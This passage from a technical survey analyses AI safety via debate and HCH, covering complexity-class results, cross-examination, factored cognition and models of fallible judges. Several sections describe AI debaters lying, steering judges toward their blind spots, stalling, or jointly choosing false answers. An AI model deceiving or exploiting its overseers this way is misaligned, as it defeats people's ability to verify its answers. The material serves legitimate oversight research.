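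In this small case he could ask her what she means, but in a long argument the judge may not have time to read the definition of every word. So the rules let a debater question a copy of the opponent, made at the moment the opponent wrote the disputed statement. The copy doesn't know what has happened in the debate since, so it has to say what "between" means without knowing which half of the argument is under attack. The questioner can put the same question to about ten such copies and choose which answer to show the judge. The judge sees the contradiction if the copies disagree, and the questioner knows which half to attack if they agree.

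Barnes and colleagues apply the same idea to a computer whose state is too large for the judge to read. In the halving method, Alice can then give only a vague description of the state at the midpoint. At first Bob can ask her about a single bit that distinguishes the two ways of reading it. After another round, the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all vague, and there may be exponentially many ways of reading each, so Bob can no longer identify which half is wrong by asking a short question.

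With copies of Alice from the start of the debate, Bob can treat her as if she had already written out every state. For example, he can ask any copy for bit 7 of the state at step 1,000,000. If the copies give one answer more than half the time, that answer is in effect Alice's commitment, and Bob can use such answers to find the first step that doesn't follow from the one before.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use "cross-examination" for their debates over a written-out computation. The copies replace the written text when it would be too long to write.

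### A formula that nobody can write down

The computer in this example follows fixed rules, so the example shows only how a short debate can reach EXP. To reach NEXP, Alice must also be able to supply an exponentially long hint. The standard example is Succinct-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to each variable makes a logical formula true. The formula is exponentially long, and the input is only a small program that describes it. Given the number of a clause, the program returns that clause, such as "x₁₇ or not x₄₀₂ or x₉". The formula might have 2¹⁰⁰ variables and even more clauses, so an assignment would take 2¹⁰⁰ bits to write down.

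Suppose Alice says that there is an assignment that satisfies every clause. The debate is then very short.

1. Alice commits to an assignment, which she keeps to herself.
2. Bob names one clause that he says the assignment violates.
3. The judge runs the program to see which variables are in the clause, and asks a separate copy of Alice for the value of each.
4. If the values make the clause true, Alice wins. Otherwise Bob does.

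If the formula has a satisfying assignment, Alice can commit to it, and Bob will have no violated clause to name. If it has none, any assignment she picks violates at least one clause, and Bob names one. The judge looks at only three of the 2¹⁰⁰ values.

The copies must not know which clause Bob has named. Consider a formula with three clauses, "x or y", "not x" and "not y". No assignment satisfies all three, but each can easily be satisfied by itself. If Alice could wait for Bob's choice, she would say that x is true for the first clause and false for the second, and she would always win.

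It doesn't help Alice either to have her copies answer at random so that she commits to nothing. Bob takes the more common answer for each variable, which gives him an assignment that must violate some clause. He names that clause and asks about each of its three variables ten times. The chance that he never hears the more common answer for a given variable is at most 1 in 1,024, so he gets all three with a probability of more than 99.7 percent and shows them to the judge. Repeated questions don't hurt an honest Alice, because her copies always give the same answers.

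Succinct-SAT is NEXP-complete, so the debate can decide every problem in NEXP. Either debater can claim that a satisfying assignment exists, so the verdict is correct whether the answer is "yes" or "no". The debate can therefore also decide every problem in coNEXP, the class in which an exponentially long hint proves a "no". Most theorists doubt that NEXP and coNEXP are equal, and if they differ, the debate can decide some problems outside NEXP. Like Hubinger's other entries, NEXP is a lower bound.

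An even longer written debate would reach EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory, which contains NEXP. Chandra and colleagues proved that two players can solve any problem in this class if they make exponentially many moves and the full record is available at the end. The judge wouldn't need to read the whole record, because Bob could point to the step he disputes. In the debate that reached only EXP, the judge kept a short note and discarded the rest, so Alice could describe the tape differently in each round as long as her description fitted the note.

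The game with copies depends on Bob knowing which assignment Alice has in mind. If only one of 2²⁰⁰ clauses is violated and he has to guess, he'll almost certainly name the wrong one. Barnes and colleagues assume he knows the assignment, because the debaters are copies of the same model. A reader objected that two copies may spend their effort on different things, just as two identical people with different puzzles would each know more about their own. Running both debaters as parts of one network that shares its internal calculations might address this.

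Barnes and colleagues also suspect that the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. They compare it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of each other and a team loses if its members play different moves. A team that always plays rock loses to paper, and a team that picks at random usually loses because its members' moves don't match. Whatever one team does, the other has a reason to change. Earlier theory suggests that such difficulties are normal for games with hidden information. *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) sets up a general model with two opposed players of unlimited power and a polynomial-time referee, in which the players' ability to randomise is essential. Feigenbaum reports that some games of this kind match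 exponential-time classes exactly, but that none matches a class as robustly as ordinary short games match PSPACE. Small changes in what each player knows may change the class.

### Why weak HCH can't guess the assignment

If the hint were short, weak HCH could try every possibility. The person at the top would ask half the copies about hints that start with 0 and half about hints that start with 1, and so on down, until each person at the bottom had one complete hint to check. A hint of 2¹⁰⁰ bits is too long to fit in a question. Someone can ask a copy for the value of x₁₇, but the copy has no assignment to look it up in. Two copies asked this question will give the same answer, since they are the same person, but somebody must have found a rule that gives the right answers for all 2¹⁰⁰ variables. In debate, Alice finds the assignment because she is an ideal player, but nobody in HCH has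 the job of finding it.

By the upper bound, if EXP and NEXP are different, no strategy for the human lets weak HCH solve every case of Succinct-SAT, whereas debate with cross-examination solves them all. If the classes are equal, some exponential-time algorithm solves Succinct-SAT, and the people in the tree can carry it out one cell at a time. Nobody knows whether the classes are equal. A proof that they differ would be a major result because it would also prove that P and NP differ, since P = NP would make EXP and NEXP equal.

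There is a loophole if we drop the assumption that the recursion ends. Suppose everyone asked about a variable follows this instruction: "Ask a copy for the value. Ask another copy whether all the clauses are satisfied. If they are, pass on the value you got. If not, report the opposite." The HCH equation requires that a person and their copies give the same answer to the same question, which here is possible only if the values satisfy every clause. The equation thus has a solution exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. But the people can't find the solution by following the instruction, because asking for a variable's value leads to the same question again. Someone would have to find it from outside, which is the magic that Christiano said he wouldn't count on.

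### Pointers

For strong HCH, Hubinger's proof goes back to a single line of people who each carry out one step, with no need to split the computation into cells. Each person passes on the whole tape using two pointers, one to the part left of the head and one to the part right of it. To move the head one cell to the right, a person attaches the symbol they've just written to the front of the left part and opens the right part just enough to see its first symbol, so they never need to know how long the tape is. Since the tape and the line of people can both be as long as the computation requires, the method works for every machine that always halts, and strong HCH therefore solves all decidable problems.

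The jump from EXP to everything decidable comes entirely from the pointers, and debate can use them to make the same jump. In a version Irving described in 2025, based on Christiano's idea of pointers, Alice commits to a table of any finite size and gives the judge pointers into it. The table can contain the complete record of a computation, with a row for each step. Bob points to any entry that doesn't follow from the row above.

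This debate would settle whether an arbitrary program ever stops. If it stops, Alice can commit to the full run. If it doesn't, every finite table offered as proof that it stops contains an error, and an ideal Bob finds it. The question is undecidable, so the ideal debaters do something no machine can. Irving called this part of the theory "very silly", because real computers don't have unlimited memory. The pointers would also need to be arbitrarily long to address so many places.

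### Proofs with a human inside

A polynomial-time judge can also reach PSPACE with a single all-powerful AI and no opponent. In the 1992 theorem IP = PSPACE, the AI convinces the judge of the answer by replying to randomly chosen questions. If this theorem applied to human judges, it would be hard to see why debate needs a second AI.

Irving argued in 2025 that it doesn't apply, because a human judge is more like an oracle than a formula. In complexity theory, an oracle is a black box that answers questions without showing how. A proof "relativises" if it still works when everyone involved can consult the same oracle. Irving proposed as a rule of thumb that a result about interactive proofs is relevant to AI safety only if it relativises.

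The proof of IP = PSPACE turns logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The judge can then put in other numbers, such as x = 7 and y = 5, which give 35 and −23. (The actual proof does this arithmetic modulo a large prime.) Checking a formula at one random point like this gives good evidence about the whole formula. But suppose part of the formula is a human's judgement of whether a contract is fair, where y = 1 means the contract has an arbitration clause and y = 0 means it doesn't. The judge would need to know how fair the contract is when y = 5, and no human can answer that. If a randomly chosen oracle takes the place of the human's judgement, a single AI can no longer convince the judge of everything in PSPACE.

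The proof for debate only matches "there is" with one player and "for every" with the other. It doesn't matter if the judge has to consult a human at the end. Irving lined up the known results in three rows:

| Class | Without relativisation | With relativisation |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One AI | Two competing AIs |
| NEXP | Two AIs that can't communicate with each other | Two competing AIs, with questions to copies of each |
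| RE | Two AIs that share entangled quantum particles | Two competing AIs, with pointers into a table of any size |

RE is the class of problems where a computer can confirm every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". One example is deciding whether a program stops.

Competition alone isn't enough to make a proof relativise. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) cites a non-relativising proof from 1997 by Feige and Kilian, who used algebraic methods to solve PSPACE problems with two competing AIs in fewer rounds. The cell-by-cell proof for weak HCH does seem to pass Irving's test if the computation asks the human only short questions, because a copy that has to imitate a step where the human is asked something can get the characters of the question from other copies, one by one, and then give its own judgement.

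In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able AIs, one of which is truthful, so they looked for single-AI proofs that relativise. A 2025 result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan rules out one that works for all computations. If the output depends on every oracle answer being right, the judge has to check them all. An extreme case is the question of whether an odd number of the 1,024 switches are on, because changing any one switch changes the answer.

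But many computations are robust, which Chen and colleagues define as giving the same output when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. The judge can then check a random sample of the answers. If the output can tolerate errors in 1 percent of them, the judge needs on the order of a hundred human judgements, even if the computation uses millions. This version of the proof assumes that the AI has limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also have versions that work against an AI with unlimited power, but these require more effort from the judge. If the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, one query is enough.

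Chen and colleagues argue that computations based on human judgement should be robust anyway, since people make mistakes, and that one could ask several people and take the majority. This protects against a careless judge, but some questions depend on a single detail. Suppose a contract has 10,000 passages and the question is whether any of them would bankrupt the person who signs it. If one passage would, a random sample of a hundred passages has a 1 percent chance of including it. Asking ten people about each sampled passage doesn't raise that chance, but an opponent who has read the contract can point straight to the passage. So relativisation doesn't prove that an opponent is always necessary, but it helps to identify the questions for which one is valuable. Irving presented the rule as a heuristic that someone might break, and noted that it covers only the limits of human judgement,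 not those of the AI.

### Can any machine play these games?

An objection in the comments on Hubinger's first post applies to all of these results. It is roughly that the arguments for the safety of debate and HCH don't establish that any machine we build is safe, because they are about ideal play and we can't build machines that play ideally. Ideal debate and ideal HCH solve problems outside P, which no machine we can build does.

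The commenter pointed out that this assumes P and PSPACE are different, which nobody has proved. The assumption became unnecessary for weak HCH a week later. P is known to be smaller than EXP, so no polynomial-time machine can give the answers that HCH gives under Hubinger's strategy.

Another commenter replied that the premises lead to a false conclusion if we take the classes literally. Hubinger assumes that a human can solve every problem in P, so if machines can't solve anything outside P, no machine can solve a problem that a human can't. But no human can multiply a trillion numbers, although that problem is in P. People can also easily solve small cases of problems that are hard in general. A complexity class describes how effort grows as questions get longer, whereas people and machines have fixed limits. A third commenter gave the example of an AI that invents a fast way to calculate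 the efficiency of a wind turbine, a problem that was already in P even though nobody had written the program.

On this view, the classes are an analogy for how far a method amplifies a human. With the right kind of help, someone who can only check short calculations gets correct answers about much longer ones. Hubinger agreed that his proofs were "something like analogies". He also accepted that arguments about ideal play don't automatically carry over to real models. He didn't count this against the methods, but thought it meant that one had to find guarantees that also hold away from the ideal. One commenter compared the results to proofs that a learning algorithm would find the best strategy with unlimited data and computing power. Although no one has unlimited data, an algorithm with such a proof still seems a better starting point than one without.

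The reply answers only part of the objection. An analogy can explain why a method ought to help, but a guarantee that holds only for ideal players doesn't apply to the players we have. The objection is weaker on individual questions, because it shows only that no efficient machine plays ideally on all questions of every length. It doesn't establish how well a machine plays on the questions people actually ask.

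If the proofs are analogies, it matters how closely they resemble what happens in practice. One commenter found Hubinger's proofs less convincing than the original one for debate, because nobody expects HCH to work by simulating Turing machines in practice. The debate proof narrows a disagreement to a point the judge can check, which is also how debate is supposed to reward honesty between real debaters. The proof for cross-examination resembles practice fairly well, since people in the OpenAI experiments did change their story to suit the question. But it also assumes that debaters can find a flaw in an exponentially large object, and real debaters may face an argument too large for either of them to search.

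### More answers or better ones

Hubinger's list gives PSPACE for debate without cross-examination, where a debater can adjust her story as she goes along, and NEXP for debate with cross-examination, where she can't. HCH reaches PSPACE, EXP or everything decidable, depending on its depth and on whether the copies can use pointers. Whether debate or HCH answers more questions therefore depends on the rules. With short messages and no pointers, debate with cross-examination answers more than HCH if EXP and NEXP differ. Strong HCH provably answers more than NEXP contains, but debate with pointers can answer as much as strong HCH.

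A larger class also gives a method no advantage on questions that a smaller class already covers. Counting primes is in PSPACE, and all of these methods give the correct count if the human follows a suitable strategy and the models are optimal. Under these assumptions the methods never disagree about the primes, so their complexity classes don't show which one to believe if two of them disagree in practice.

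When debate and HCH disagree, at least one assumption has failed, and the complexity classes don't describe what happens then. A person who makes a mistake once in a trillion steps would make about 10¹⁸ mistakes in a run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The models may also fall short of optimal play. According to Hubinger, debate reaches no further than NP if we count only the answers that a polynomial-time human can verify without assuming optimal play. Beyond NP, as one commenter put it, trusting the model means trusting that training has reached the optimum.

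A method in a higher complexity class can give unreliable people more help in noticing errors, but it isn't necessarily more trustworthy, because reaching that class can require more assumptions. Cross-examination exposes contradictions that an ordinary debate would miss. But to get from PSPACE to NEXP, the designers have to keep the copies from learning what has happened in the debate, and Bob has to know an assignment that Alice has never written down. If he doesn't, he names the wrong clause, and the judge checks it correctly and declares Alice the winner.

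## Formal models of explanation and who has to find the argument

In the complexity proofs, we choose the judge or the human's strategy to suit the problem, but a real person's abilities are fixed. So we have to ask whether there is an explanation that person can follow, and who has to find it. In HCH the person and their copies have to find it, while in a debate the debaters do.

### Strong and weak factored cognition

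The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah explained this difference in a comment on researcher Abram Demski's post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020). Shah divided the factored cognition hypothesis into two versions.

- In the strong version, a human can either answer any question correctly or split it into subquestions and combine the subanswers into the right answer.
- In the weak version, every question with a correct answer has a tree of decompositions that a human can check. At the bottom of the tree, the human can verify each answer directly. Everywhere else, they can verify an answer if they have the correct subanswers, and they never accept a wrong answer when the subanswers are correct.

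Suppose someone knows school arithmetic but has never seen a proof that there are infinitely many primes. Euclid's proof starts with any finite list of primes, multiplies them together and adds 1. For the list 2, 3, 5 and 7, this gives 211. The result must have a prime factor, and that factor can't be on the list, because dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. So no finite list contains all the primes. The person can check each of these steps but might never think of multiplying the primes and adding 1. So there is a tree they can verify, but they may fail to find it.

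HCH needs the strong version because everyone in the tree is a copy of the same person, and each copy has to decide what to ask. Amplification needs it too, since the model learns from a human who splits up the questions. Debate needs only the weak version, but it also needs debaters who can find the whole tree. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) divide the work the same way, with a debater who proposes the decomposition and a judge who only has to be able to verify it.

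### Why an honest first debater wins

Under the weak version, Shah could prove that honesty wins for the debater who speaks first. Let A be the correct answer to the question, and let T be a finite tree that supports it. Alice answers A and then follows a simple rule:

1. If the current question is at the bottom of T, she states its answer and the judge verifies it.
2. Otherwise, she states the subquestions and subanswers from T and says that they establish her answer.

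Bob must either concede or dispute one of the subanswers. If he disputes one, its subquestion, one level further down, becomes the current question. If T has d levels below the top, he can do this at most d times before they reach the bottom, where the judge verifies Alice's answer. She therefore wins whatever Bob does, so honesty is optimal for her. If both debaters answer at the same time, the same strategy wins at least half the time, which is the most that anyone can guarantee in a symmetric zero-sum game.

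The proof assumes that T is finite and that Alice knows T. The debate must last at least d rounds. If debates can have at most N rounds, every question must have a tree with at most N levels, and Shah thought it was probably false that every question does. Bob also has to dispute a specific claim that Alice has made.

The proof so far doesn't rule out that a false opening could also win. To do so, we use the condition that the judge never accepts a wrong answer when the subanswers are correct. As in the multiplication example, a false answer then always depends on a false part that Bob can dispute, so Alice loses as long as the judge doesn't reward an argument that is unfinished when time runs out.

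Demski objected to the rule that Bob must dispute something Alice has said. In his example, Alice says that 2 + 2 = 4, because 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. Bob ignores this and says that 2 + 2 = 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. If Alice asks why 2 + 3 = 6, he says that 2 + 4 = 7, and so on. The sums stand for claims that the judge can't check directly. Every inference Bob makes is valid, but his argument never reaches anything the judge can verify. Alice's argument would end after one or two steps, so Bob will try to keep the debate on his own.

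Shah preferred rules that make each side respond to the other's claims. If debaters kept returning to their own arguments instead, he suggested, the judge could follow both arguments, using twice the resources. Beth Barnes, who worked on OpenAI's debate experiments, added that an answer whose tree fits within the length of the debate beats any answer whose tree doesn't. That resolves the 2 + 2 example, but doesn't help when the honest answer also needs a tree that is too deep.

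### Explanations with difficulties

Rafael Harth built a numerical model of the weak version. His "cognition space" for a person pairs every statement the person could consider with a number for how hard it is for them to verify. We can choose the scale so that 1 is the hardest they can verify. "There are infinitely many primes" is easy to understand, but its difficulty is well above 1 for someone who has never seen a proof.

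An explanation of a statement is a list of other statements, plus the claim that together they imply it. Harth treats this claim like any other statement, so Bob can dispute it too. Anyone who rejects the explained statement must then reject either a statement on the list or the claim that the list implies it.

In his game, Ideal Debate, Alice gives an answer and an explanation, and Bob points to one statement in the explanation. Alice either explains that statement or ends the debate, which she must do after a finite number of steps. When she ends it, the judge tries to verify the statement. Alice wins only if the judge is confident that it is true, so a judge who is 80 percent sure decides for Bob. In the example with the primes, Bob might point to the claim that 211 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7, and Alice can stop there because the judge can do that division.

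Ideal debaters can plan everything in advance. Alice's plan is a tree T, with an explanation for each statement that she would explain further if Bob pointed to it. Bob then chooses a path p through T, and the difficulty d(p) is that of the statement at the end. Alice wants the hardest path to be as easy as possible, so an honest answer wins if

min over T, max over p in T, of d(p) ≤ 1

Harth also proves an equivalent condition that doesn't mention debaters. Let D₀ be the set of statements the person can verify directly. D₁ adds every statement with an explanation made up of statements in D₀, D₂ adds every statement with an explanation made up of statements in D₁, and so on. Alice can win with the honest answer exactly when the answer is in one of these sets. For example, if it is in D₅, she gives an explanation made up of statements in D₄. Whichever one Bob points to has an explanation from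 D₃, so they reach D₀ after at most five steps. Conversely, if she has a winning plan, the statements where it stops are in D₀, the ones they explain are in D₁, and so on up to the answer.

There is no such theorem for HCH. Whether HCH finds an answer depends on which subquestions the person thinks of, and Harth concluded that one can't formalize this without leaving out the process that matters.

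### One easy explanation among many

Harth illustrates the difference with an exercise. Suppose the right answer has n possible explanations, and a person in HCH can look at 100 of them, chosen at random. The person succeeds if the difficulties in at least one of those 100 add up to no more than 100. One of the n explanations consists of a single statement of difficulty 1 and an implication of difficulty 1, for a total of 2. Every other explanation contains a statement of difficulty 10¹⁰⁰.

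If the 100 explanations are all different, the chance of missing the easy one is 1 − 100/n.

| Possible explanations | Chance that the person misses the easy one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99% |

Ideal Debate has the same person and the same statements as HCH. Alice knows the easy explanation and gives it straight away. Bob can only point to a statement of difficulty 1, which the judge can verify, so Alice wins however large n is.

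But the people in HCH can divide up a search, as they did with short hints. With a million explanations, 10,000 copies could each check a different hundred, and one of them would find the easy one. Harth excludes this brute-force search because he wants each decomposition to make the question simpler. Shah thinks it should be allowed because amplification is meant to approximate enormous trees, perhaps with 2¹⁰⁰ people. He had also noted in his comment that, depending on how much computation we allow, the weak version of factored cognition might imply the strong one if people can search through all possible trees.

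Suppose the people in the tree search for an explanation by brute force, each checking one text. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are about 3.5 × 10²⁹ texts of 20 characters, so 2¹⁰⁰ people could check them all, but not all those of 21. "Multiply the list together and add 1" has 36 characters, and checking every text of that length would take about 2¹⁷⁷ people, which requires only 77 more levels in the tree. An unlimited HCH could therefore find any short explanation this way, provided that the person thinks of the search and never accepts a bad explanation. Even if only a tiny share of the roughly 10⁵³ texts were convincing nonsense, there would be a great many of them.

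Another reason Harth doubts that HCH would find good explanations is that people ask better questions as they begin to understand a problem. Suppose each answer increases understanding by a fixed percentage. Someone who asks 60 questions in an hour and gains 10 percent from each ends up with about 300 times their initial understanding. Someone who thinks alone for a century might gain only a thousandth as much per question, but after a million questions their understanding would have grown by a factor of more than 10⁴³. Nobody in HCH has a century to think, and although a copy can suggest what to ask next, Harth suspects that finding the right question is about as hard as solving the problem. He bases this on a few examples and his own experience, so the exponential growth is only a rough picture.

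Debate leaves the search for arguments to the debaters, who have to learn which ones the judge accepts. Lechner and colleagues show how this can go wrong even when the debate is about the same yes-or-no question every time. Alice has a good argument, which leads the judge to the right answer whatever Bob says, and a bad one, which leads the judge to believe Bob. She starts with a random answer and a random argument, and tries another combination only when she loses. She has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the bad argument. If Bob always agrees with her, she then wins every time, so she never changes her answer and is wrong forever. If Bob always objects, she makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

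If we train Bob only to minimise his losses in the worst case, he has no reason to object. He always loses to an Alice who already knows the answer and the good argument, so every strategy is equally good. Lechner and colleagues therefore count only the losses that Bob could have avoided. Even then, opposition isn't always best. In another of their examples, opposed debaters can be wrong in half the rounds, while debaters who cooperate are wrong at most once.

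### What counts as a correct answer

Demski was unsure whether HCH is a good standard for answers, and wanted an argument for debate that doesn't rely on it. He assumed that every bad argument has a defeater. Shah tried to show that this assumption already implies the weak version of factored cognition. To support an answer A, Shah's tree starts with the best defeater of A, called B, followed by the best defeater of B, called C. If C holds, B fails and A stands. C has to be checked in the same way, so the tree continues until nobody has anything to add.

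One difficulty is that a human can't verify that B is the best defeater, since this depends on everything the debaters could have said. Shah responded by defining a version of the hypothesis in which such claims count as verified. Demski pointed out that this gives the human an oracle for optimal play, though he allowed that a person with access to a perfectly played debate would have such an oracle.

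A larger disagreement was over the word "correct". Under the weak version, every question with a correct answer has a tree. Demski asked what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. If it was fish and no evidence of it survives, "fish" is the correct answer, but no argument leads to it, however long. Shah agreed that debate wouldn't produce that answer. He said that by a correct answer he meant the one we would want an AI to give if we knew everything it knows. Here, the AI would answer that nobody can tell, or guess based on what ancient Greeks usually ate. If Bob claimed to know more, Alice could challenge him to prove it, and he would fail.

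Demski then distinguished two other meanings of "correct". It might mean that an answer has an honest argument with enough information to convince a human, or that the answer is what HCH would say. He accepted Shah's derivation for the first meaning, but thought it then had little to do with factored cognition.

For the second meaning, Demski offered PSPACE problems as a counterexample. He supposed that HCH can solve them but saw no reason to think his own version of debate could. In the standard proofs, the judge accepts a claim about a huge computation if the opponent leaves it unchallenged. Demski's judge considers each claim on its merits, without assuming that either debater is honest. Such a judge can check a short route for a travelling salesman but has no reason to believe an unsupported figure for the number of primes below 2²⁰⁰. Alice might give the right figure and lose because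 she can't justify it well enough to the judge. Demski therefore expected his version to solve only problems in NP.

Shah realized that he had been calling an answer honest if the arguments for it eventually have no defeaters. He accepted that Demski's assumption didn't seem to imply weak factored cognition, and that the main points of their discussion didn't depend on factored cognition. Such definitions matter when comparing debate with HCH, because if "correct" means "convincing after an honest debate" in the claim about debate and "what HCH would say" in the claim about HCH, both methods can give correct answers and still disagree.

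### Counterarguments without end

Shah's proof requires a finite tree. Demski worried that nearly every argument, honest or not, might have a counterargument that convinces the judge. The losing debater would then have no reason to give up, and whoever spoke last would win.

He proposed solving this with a scoring rule that isn't zero-sum. A debater gets 1 point for an apparently decisive reply, and the opponent loses 2. Suppose Bob has lost the honest argument but can think of a convincing lie, and there is a 10 percent chance that the debate ends before Alice can refute it. If he lost only 1 point when refuted, lying would earn him 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 points on average, so he would lie. If he loses 2 points, the average is 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so he does better to concede.

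Shah objected that the same penalty can silence an honest debater. If Alice opens with a lie, Bob can earn a point by refuting it. But if he thinks she is much more likely than not to respond with another convincing lie, he expects to lose more than he gains, so he concedes and the lie goes unrefuted.

Shah also objected more generally that the new scoring rule does not help in either of two cases. If every statement has a convincing counterargument, nothing within the game distinguishes honest statements from dishonest ones, so no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. If dishonest replies always run out before the debate ends, honesty already wins under ordinary zero-sum scoring.

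Demski conceded that his rule was useful only under rather strange assumptions. He relied instead on the hope that lies are harder to find than honest replies, at least during training, and said that working through the argument had left him with somewhat less faith in debate. We can't use that hope to defend the verdict of an ideal debate, because ideal debaters find every convincing argument, however hard it is to find.

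### Debates in which debaters can only reveal facts

In Harth's exercise, debate reaches an answer that a person with limited search in HCH will probably miss. Kovařík and Carey's feature-debate model, introduced earlier with the example of 1,024 switches, gives examples of the reverse. In that model, the truth wins if each debater can reveal every fact that the answer depends on, but it can lose if the answer depends on even one fact more than each debater can reveal.

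Suppose again that each switch was set by a coin flip and each debater can reveal ten, but the question is whether thirty particular switches are all on, and they are. The honest debater reveals ten of them, and the other debater reveals ten irrelevant switches. The judge still hasn't seen twenty of the thirty, so the judge puts the chance that all are on at 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, and the verdict is "almost certainly not". In HCH, thirty copies could look at one switch each, and the person at the top would get the right answer. Kovařík and Carey also show that a single missing fact can be enough to make the verdict wrong. If the facts are dials that could point anywhere, and the question is whether they all point exactly to the maximum, one unseen dial leaves the judge sure that the answer is no.

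This judge ignores that someone chose which evidence to show. A more suspicious judge would wonder why the second debater never revealed a switch that was off, since a single one would have settled the debate.

Ignoring how evidence was selected can also make the verdict depend on the number of debaters. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) considers debaters who mainly want the judge to choose their answer but would slightly prefer the judge to be wrong. There are two possible answers, and the true one is a little easier to support. With two debaters, both tell the truth, because the true answer wins when each side has the same number of debaters. With three, all choose the false answer, because the side with more debaters can present more evidence, and the first debater to lie can count on the others to join in.

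Kovařík and Carey also describe debates in which the judge keeps changing sides. Suppose each of the thirty switches had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being on, but all of them happen to be on. The question is whether an odd number are on. Each time a debater reveals a switch that is on, the judge is at least 97 percent sure that no others are on, and changes their answer. Twenty turns aren't enough to reveal all thirty, so the last speaker can always flip the answer or leave it as it is.

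A debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The judge expected neither, but hearing about the problem makes the judge doubtful, and the honest debater has to spend time explaining the solution. If each objection takes one fact to raise and three to answer, three objections use up nine of the honest debater's ten turns.

Kovařík and Carey suggest detecting such failures by reversing the order in which the debaters speak. If this changes the result a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. The test would detect the judge who keeps changing sides, but it would miss the first example, in which the verdict is almost completely wrong whoever speaks first.

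Some questions are easier because each further fact can change the answer only half as much as the one before. A debate on such a question can get close to the truth without revealing every fact. Under Kovařík and Carey's bound for one such case, the verdict is within about 0.03 of the truth after 25 rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1.

If the facts are independent pieces of evidence, the order of speaking no longer matters, because their effects add up. The verdict can still be wrong when one side has more evidence than it has time to present. Suppose each fact doubles the odds in favour of its side, and there are 40 facts for "yes" and 10 for "no". If each debater presents ten facts, the judge ends up at even odds, although all the facts together favour "yes" by about a billion to one.

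A judge can sometimes tell which side has more evidence without hearing it all. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagine a politician who asks two economists about the effects of raising the minimum wage. One economist has 32 historical examples that support their side and the other has 8, but the politician has time to check only four from each. In one of the paper's solutions, the politician announces a random ranking of possible submissions in advance and picks whoever submits the higher-ranked one. If each economist submitted a single example, the one with less evidence would win 20 percent of the time (8 out of 40). But 32 examples can make 35,960 sets of four, and 8 can make only 70, so if the politician ranks sets of four, the economist with less evidence wins only about 0.2 percent of the time. The economists have to search for their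 highest-ranked set, while the politician only has to check and compare two sets.

The rule relies on the correct side having many more examples, so it wouldn't help with a question that a single fact can decide. Heckett and Conitzer also prove that it is NP-complete to determine whether an error-free rule exists for a given set of possible situations, so designing a fair debate can itself be a hard problem.

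Kovařík and Carey think a more promising remedy is to let debaters make claims about many facts at once and hold them to those claims. Alice can then say that all thirty switches are on, and Bob has to name one he claims is off. The judge checks that switch and sees that it is on. For more complicated questions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly reduce what the judge has to check by having Alice write out the intermediate results.

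With this rule, the judge reaches the answer that the thirty copies found in HCH. HCH did better in this example only because the debaters couldn't make such claims. Similarly, debate did better in Harth's exercise only because the person could look at no more than 100 explanations. For the same person, either method can find an answer that the other misses, depending on what the rules let the debaters say and how much the copies can search.

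## Arguments about fallible judges and adversarial selection

Shah's proof, Harth's model and the PSPACE theorem all need a judge who never gets a small claim wrong. In the theorem's case, Irving and colleagues hoped a richer theory would remove this simplification. Real people do get small claims wrong, and how much this harms debate and HCH depends largely on who chooses the claims they judge.

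### A toy model of a judge who makes mistakes

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a person misjudges one small claim in 10,000, with each mistake independent of the others. Suppose also that the answer to a question rests on a tree of 1,000 claims, and a single mistake makes it wrong. In HCH, people judge all 1,000 claims, so the chance of a wrong answer is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent.

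The judge in a debate decides only the final claim, so it matters what kind of mistake the judge makes. A slip, such as misreading a digit, is a mistake the judge probably wouldn't repeat. Debaters can't predict slips, so the judge gets the final claim wrong one time in 10,000, whoever is debating. A blind spot is a claim the judge would get wrong every time. Ideal debaters know all the judge's blind spots and steer the debate towards the ones that favor their side.

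Suppose Alice has the right answer and a tree of 1,000 true claims to support it. If one of the claims is a blind spot, Bob points to it, and the judge wrongly rejects it. This happens 9.5 percent of the time, as in HCH. But there may be several ways to show that the answer is right. If Alice has three trees that share no claims, she can use one that has no blind spot, so she loses only if all three have one, which happens 0.095³, or about 0.09 percent, of the time. People in HCH could also work through all three trees and take the majority answer, but they would still be wrong about 2.5 percent of the time, because they don't know which trees contain the mistakes.

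Now suppose Alice has a wrong answer, and each argument for it contains one false claim. Bob points to the false claim, so Alice wins only if it is a blind spot. With one argument, her chance is 1 in 10,000. If she can search through 100,000 arguments, each with a different false claim, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 99.995 percent.

| | If mistakes are slips | If mistakes are blind spots |
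|---|---|---|
| HCH gets a tree of 1,000 claims wrong | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Honest Alice loses with one tree | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| Honest Alice loses with three trees | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Lying Alice wins with one argument | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Lying Alice wins with 100,000 arguments | 0.01% | 99.995% |

Alice may be able to win on the same question whether she opens honestly with the right answer or lies and opens with a wrong one. The debate then has no single verdict.

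### When the choice of argument helps and when it hurts

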